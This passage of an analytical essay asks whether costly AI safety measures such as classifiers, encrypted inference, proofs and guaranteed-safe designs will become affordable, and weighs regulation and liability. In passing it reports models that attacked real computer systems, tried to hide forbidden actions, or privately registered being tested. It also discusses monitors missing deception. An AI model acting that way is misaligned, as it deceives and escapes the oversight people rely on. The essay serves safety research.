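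Newer tools can answer narrower questions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. The reconstruction fails if the description leaves out too much, so the first copy learns to write informative descriptions. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model's internal states represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

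If each description were 100 tokens long, using such a tool to describe the state behind every token of an answer would take about 100 times as much computation as writing the answer. Describing one state in 10,000 would add about 1%.

Lindsey's main reasons for narrowing Anthropic's interpretability research were that the full goal was too far away and that the company needed to find out why recent models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Apple, by contrast, narrowed its use of FHE because encrypting more would have taken too much computation.

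### Is safety cheap, or do companies use only cheap measures?

Anthropic's latest classifiers have an overhead factor of about 1.01, while running a language model under encryption has one of about 10,000. Encryption therefore adds about a million times as much overhead as the classifiers.

Selection explains part of this gap, because a measure that doubled the computation might never reach the stage where a company tests it on real traffic and publishes the overhead. Cunningham and colleagues write that the extra computation and refusals from the 2025 classifiers limited their use in practice, although the classifiers added less than a quarter to the computation. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers can easily switch to a competitor's model. The limit for memory defences is also 10%. Encrypted inference, proofs of inference and private training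 from scratch are still mostly confined to research and small models.

But the classifiers became both much cheaper and harder to break, which selection does not explain. They improved partly through better engineering and partly because the large classifier ran on only 5.5% of the traffic. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes similarly reserving far more expensive measures for the fewer than 1% of tasks that could lead to a catastrophe.

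Whether this is practical depends on both the overhead factor and the share of tasks. If all tasks are the same size, using a measure with a factor of 10 on 1% of them adds 9% to the total. With a factor of 100, it adds 99%, and developers would have to limit the measure to one task in a thousand to keep the increase near 10%. With a factor of 10,000, the limit would be one task in 100,000. Developers would also need a low-overhead way to recognise the dangerous tasks, and any it missed would not get the stronger protection.

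Companies could accept much higher overheads for AI systems that do alignment research, because these systems don't have to compete for customers. In Leike's example, the research would cost 1% as much as developing a new model, so a 1,000% tax would raise that share to only 11%. Leike considers even a 100-fold performance tax potentially acceptable for such work. Delay would be a bigger problem, because developers would have to slow or pause development of more capable models if alignment research fell behind.

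## Does the record carry over to AI safety?

The cost of running Anthropic's classifiers fell about 29-fold within a year, while language models run under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) still take about 10,000 times as long as ordinary ones after 17 years of work on FHE. These facts can support a hopeful or a pessimistic forecast about expensive AI safety measures. The hopeful forecast is about how far costs will eventually fall, and the pessimistic one is about what companies will do in the meantime, so both could be right.

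### Two arguments

The hopeful argument goes like this:

1. The costs of several strong guarantees have fallen by orders of magnitude.
2. AI safety measures are similar to those guarantees in the ways that made the costs fall.
3. Expensive AI safety measures will therefore become affordable.

MIT physicist Tegmark and AI researcher Omohundro (2023) hold a version of this view in *Provably safe systems*. They expect AI to make proofs of safety "increasingly routine", and they don't expect the proved systems to perform worse. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) add in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that once someone has written good specifications and found verification methods that scale, developers could spread the cost over many AI systems, so each new one should cost much less to verify. Both papers rely on progress in automated proof. For cryptography, Buterin's forecast comes closest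 to the hopeful argument.

The pessimistic argument starts from adoption:

1. People mostly reject protections that cost more than a modest amount.
2. AI developers compete, so a developer that pays for an expensive safety measure falls behind those that don't.
3. Developers will therefore drop expensive measures, or dilute them until they are cheap.

The 10% limit that Szekeres and colleagues found for memory defences supports the claim about cost, and Leike suspected a similar limit for AI. Dalrymple and colleagues write that any costly safety measure, in AI or elsewhere, gives people an incentive to ignore it. Tegmark and Omohundro described companies as racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and saw little sign that the regulations then being drafted would withstand the pressure. So the same people supply premises for both arguments. Tegmark and Omohundro avoid the pessimistic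 conclusion by proposing that proofs of safety be compulsory as well as cheap.

### Are the five technologies typical?

The computation needed for FHE, SNARKs and MPC fell by orders of magnitude. The labour needed for formal verification fell less, and the accuracy lost to differential privacy on CIFAR-10 did not fall at all. Even a large fall doesn't necessarily make a protection practical, since using a SNARK to prove that an arbitrary program ran correctly still takes about 20,000 times as much processor time as running it.

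The five technologies are also a biased sample, because people mostly study protections that survived. Suppose researchers had proposed 40 strong but expensive protections, and eight later became much cheaper. Someone who knew only the five most famous successes might expect the next proposal to succeed too, even though only one in five had. Nobody has a full list of the protections actually proposed, so the real success rate is unknown. Digital's secure kernel and Intel's memory checks count as failures, and program obfuscation may turn out to be one too.

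A smaller bias in the other direction comes from leaving out protections that became so cheap that people no longer think of them as expensive. Busy websites once bought special hardware to encrypt their connections, but in 2010 the Google engineer Adam Langley reported that encryption took less than 1% of the processor time on the company's web-facing servers.

The record probably looks too hopeful because it favors technologies that survived. It is decent evidence that some expensive AI safety measures will become much cheaper, but poor evidence about any particular one, because nobody knows yet which measures will survive.

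### Exact definitions of success

The claim that AI safety measures are similar is harder to defend. When Zahur, Rosulek and Evans removed a ciphertext from the garbled AND gate, they could prove that Bob still learned nothing he shouldn't. The definition of security stayed the same, so the saving didn't come from weakening it. Cryptographers can therefore compete on efficiency and use proofs to show that the guarantee still holds.

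Many AI safety aims, such as honest answers and advice that doesn't manipulate, have no exact definition. Researchers instead measure something related, like how often attacks succeed. Attackers rarely broke Anthropic's latest classifiers, but their success rate depends on who attacked and which methods they tried, and a new method could quickly raise it.

Without an exact definition of a protection, a company can weaken it while cutting its cost and not notice. Suppose the company replaces a monitor with one that costs half as much, and both catch 95% of the cases in a test set of known deceptions. If the cheaper monitor misses a kind of deception that the old one caught but the test set doesn't contain, part of the saving came from weaker protection. The Census Bureau also gained accuracy by weakening its privacy guarantee, but it had to publish a larger epsilon, so its critics could see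 the change.

AI safety aims vary a good deal in this respect. Some are ordinary security problems, such as keeping a model's weights secret, proving which model produced an answer, or showing that the software confining a model has no memory errors. The record applies almost directly to these. Researchers can at least count attacks and refusals for filters against weapons advice, but they can't yet say exactly what a cheaper method for honesty would have to preserve.

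A formal definition can also come after years of practical work. Statisticians had been swapping census records to protect privacy for years when Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined differential privacy in 2006. Dalrymple and colleagues write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of engineering later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. They hope for a similar change in AI, though a bridge has far fewer ways to fail than a system that talks to millions of people.

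### AI systems with proved safety

Tegmark and Omohundro propose letting AI discover useful algorithms, then having AI write ordinary code that does the same job, along with a proof that the code meets a specification. Chips would run only code that has a valid proof. An AI could not prove a false statement, however intelligent it became. The program that checks the proofs can also be very small, and Tegmark and Omohundro cite one with 300 lines.

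They describe finding a proof as a search problem, which becomes much easier when the proof can be split into parts. There are about a trillion candidates for a 40-bit proof, but only about two million in total if it divides into two independent 20-bit halves.

Their optimism about proof-writing has held up well, since AI agents wrote millions of lines of proof in 2026. But their approach also requires someone to turn a neural network into ordinary code, because they consider the insides of a language model too messy to verify. They argue that this need not reduce performance, because neural networks are special in how well they learn, and other programs can run just as efficiently once the learning is over.

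The evidence for this comes from small examples. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes software that examined a trained network and wrote Python code for the addition algorithm the network had learned, which let the team prove the code correct. Nobody has done anything similar for a whole language model, and the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved away from trying to explain such models completely.

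Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more flexible design with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI's behaviour meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier's guarantee may be a full proof or a limit on the probability of harm.

For example, an AI might control the drain of a 100-litre water tank. The world model allows for an inflow of zero to five litres a minute, and the specification forbids an overflow. The AI proposes to keep the drain shut for ten minutes. If the tank contains 40 litres, the level can't exceed 90 litres, so the verifier accepts the plan. If it contains 55 litres, the level could reach 105, so the verifier rejects the plan and a simpler backup controller opens the drain.

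The world model doesn't have to predict the inflow, as long as the inflow stays within the model's limits. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, stresses this point in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model can be accurate without being exact, and a monitor can check for signs that the model is wrong. In the example, a sensor could hand control to the backup if the inflow exceeded five litres a minute.

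Critics doubt that this works for the dangers that matter most. In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Andrew Dickson points out that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. NASA engineers used formal verification to rule out certain software faults in the Perseverance rover's lander. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software. Removing every software fault would therefore reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

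Dickson also discusses a proposal to prove that a DNA sequence is harmless before a machine makes it. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do might require simulating a human body for years, whereas in 2022 leading researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A commenter replied that supporters had also suggested a narrower proposal, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That seems achievable for pathogens on a list, but it would give much less protection against one that an AI had invented.

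Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that someone using a world model would still have to show that it matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds also expects machine learning to keep outperforming verified software at the tasks machine learning does best, so a developer who used only verified software would be uncompetitive. In a comment on Ammann's article, Hatfield-Dodds called the whole approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration.

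Tegmark and Omohundro argue more abstractly for insisting on proof. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, some sequence of events must violate it, and a hostile AI might find that sequence. This is right in principle, but a proof can exist and still be far too long to find. Even a machine with 1,000 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, too many to check one by one. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspected that a provably safe AGI could not be built because it would need an infeasible amount of computing.

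Even with unlimited computing power, a cautious world model can make the AI less useful. The owner of a water tank loses very little by assuming the highest possible inflow. A chatbot's world model, however, would have to set limits on how a sentence could affect its reader. To be reliably right, it would have to treat almost any sentence as possibly misleading to someone, and the verifier would then block almost every answer. With a less cautious model, the chatbot could say more, but the guarantee might be false. Another commenter on Ammann's article asked what fraction of economically valuable work the approach could cover. That fraction affects the cost of the approach more than the verifier's speed does.

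Ammann presents the approach as worth serious investment, not as a complete solution. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that even if the ambitious projects fail, more modest ones may succeed, such as verified sensors, remote kill switches and chips that work only in a permitted location. These have fairly exact specifications and would not need a model of human psychology.

### How long the costs would take to fall

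A protection whose excess cost is 10,000 times that of the task itself would need a 100,000-fold fall to add only 10%. A measure that adds 25% needs only a fivefold fall to reach 5%. The table applies three yearly rates of decline to both. The Real World Crypto speakers claimed the sevenfold rate for FHE, the 2.4-fold rate is the average improvement in the time for one FHE bootstrap, and the 1.5-fold rate is the average fall in SNARK overhead since 2013.

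| Improvement per year | From 10,000 to 0.1 | From 25% to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 7-fold | 5.9 years | 0.8 years |
| 2.4-fold | 13 years | 1.8 years |
| 1.5-fold | 28 years | 4 years |

The times in the middle column are probably too short. The two FHE rates include gains from faster chips, which also speed up the unprotected program. The last stage may also be the hardest. A protection with an overhead factor of 11 does ten units of extra work for every useful one, and its designers would have to eliminate 99% of that extra work to reach a factor of 1.1. No general-purpose FHE or SNARK system has come close to that stage.

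AI is improving faster than any of these rates. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold a year. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

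If that trend continued, the horizon would reach about a month of full-time work in 0.8 years and about a working year in 1.8 years. A measure that costs 25% today could therefore become cheap while AI systems still somewhat resemble current ones. In 5.9 years, the horizon would grow more than 800,000-fold, to roughly 12,000 years of one person's work. That figure is too extreme to be a forecast, but a protection that takes six years or more to become affordable would have to work on AI systems very different from those its designers had in mind.

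The doubling time seems fairly reliable for the tasks METR uses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by ErnestScribbler, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at this pace that is only about four months of progress.

It is less clear whether the trend describes ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google, all for an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If real work followed the same trend with a delay, the delay would be about a year and a half. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon had recently grown much more slowly than the extrapolations, so developers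 of safety measures may have more time than the METR trend suggests.

### AI speeds up the cost-cutting too

The rates in the table mostly come from years when people did nearly all the research, but AI could make future costs fall faster. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a METR study found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains.

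If research on FHE also went twice as fast, an improvement of 2.4-fold a year would become 5.8-fold, and the 13 years in the table would fall to about six and a half. But if AI also doubled the speed of AI progress, models would be just as capable when encryption became affordable as they would have been after 13 years at the old speeds. AI helps safety catch up only if it speeds up work on safety more than work on capabilities.

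The record might carry over to some safety measures. An agent trying to make a SNARK prover faster can run the new version, time it and confirm that the proofs still pass. Attempts to reduce the computation FHE requires can be tested in a similar way, and an agent writing a formal proof can run a checker on each attempt. AI companies can train models on such tasks with automatic rewards, and models have improved most on these tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the recent acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

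METR's tests of judgement support that warning. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether a cheaper monitor would still detect an unfamiliar kind of deception is probably closer to these tasks than to speeding up a prover. AI may therefore cut costs fastest for measures that already have exact definitions, and the others may fall further behind.

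A shortage of computing power could also limit the speedup. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, regards the twofold gain as evidence against the view that such a shortage makes extra research labour nearly useless, but still thinks it could slow progress later. Safety researchers would then need some of the chips that their companies want for training and running models.

### A constant percentage of a growing bill

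Even if a safety measure's percentage overhead stays constant, its cost in dollars can grow. A company that spends $1 billion a year on running its models would pay $50 million a year for a measure that adds 5%. If the cost of running its models tripled every year, after three years that cost would be $27 billion, and the measure would add $1.35 billion.

That gives managers more reason to weaken the measure to save money. But the company is presumably selling much more by then, and its disadvantage against a competitor without the measure is still 5%. The larger bill also makes research on efficiency more worthwhile. Halving the overhead would have saved $25 million in the first year, but would save $675 million in the later one. If outsiders can't tell whether the company has made the measure more efficient or weakened it, weakening it is probably easier.

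By contrast, a cost that developers pay only once becomes a smaller share of the computing bill as that bill grows. A $50 million proof would be 5% of the original bill but less than 0.2% of the later one. Dalrymple and colleagues hope for this kind of saving. It depends on the proof staying valid, and one change to less than 5% of seL4's code required about a person-year of repairs to its proof. A proof about one model's weights would be useless for the next model, but a proof about the chips or the software around the models could last for years.

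The unprotected version can also improve in ways that the protected version can't copy. Many recent language models use only a small part of their weights for each token, and which part they use depends on the text. A server running FHE has only the encrypted text, so it would normally have to calculate with all the weights. If the unprotected model needs only a twentieth of them, its computation falls by up to 95%, which raises the overhead factor of encryption by up to 20 times. At an improvement of 2.4-fold a year, cryptographers would need more than three years to offset a 20-fold increase.

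### What funding, regulation and liability would change

People are more willing to accept high overhead than the pessimistic argument implies. The Danish farmers accepted a huge overhead factor for one small calculation, and an AI developer might similarly accept a large overhead to protect a few dangerous tasks. But a measure that applies to every token, such as encrypted inference, is much more like the memory defences that the 10% limit is based on.

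Funding mainly supports the hopeful argument. Billions from blockchain companies helped make SNARKs practical, and governments could fund similar work on AI safety. Where a safety aim has no exact definition, funding better definitions and tests may be more useful than funding faster software. Research funding does little about competition until costs fall, but a subsidy for running costs would work sooner. If a government paid the full extra cost of a measure that adds 25%, developers that adopted it would no longer have higher costs than those that didn't.

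Regulation directly reduces the competitive disadvantage of paying for safety, because rivals have to pay too. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to drug approval, where a company must satisfy the regulator before selling a drug. Such a rule also gives companies a reason to invest in safety research. Tegmark has argued that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal. But developers outside the rule's reach would still have lower costs, as would anyone running an open-weight model without the required protection. This is why Tegmark and Omohundro want chips to enforce the rule.

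A regulator can also enforce only what it can check. It can require a memory-safety proof or an epsilon below 2, but it can't inspect a model for "honesty" without a test for it. Under the US government's C2 rule, companies built what the rule required and few attempted more. AI developers might likewise meet a vague requirement in the cheapest way. Dalrymple and colleagues think formal specifications have an advantage here because outsiders can read and dispute them. Rival countries could also check each other's proofs without much trust, much as they used inspections to check compliance with nuclear treaties. That could reduce competition between governments as well as between companies.

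Liability makes it more expensive to leave out a safety measure. Suppose a company would have to pay for any damage it causes, and a $50 million measure would remove a 1% yearly chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The measure would save the company an average of $100 million a year, so the company should adopt it even if its competitors do not.

This works less well for catastrophes. If the measure instead prevents a 0.1% annual chance of $1 trillion in damage, it is worth $1 billion a year to society. But a company worth $20 billion can't lose more than that, so to its owners the measure is worth only $20 million a year, less than it costs. A law could require developers to carry insurance for the full amount, but an insurer would need to be able to estimate the risk and pay a trillion-dollar claim.
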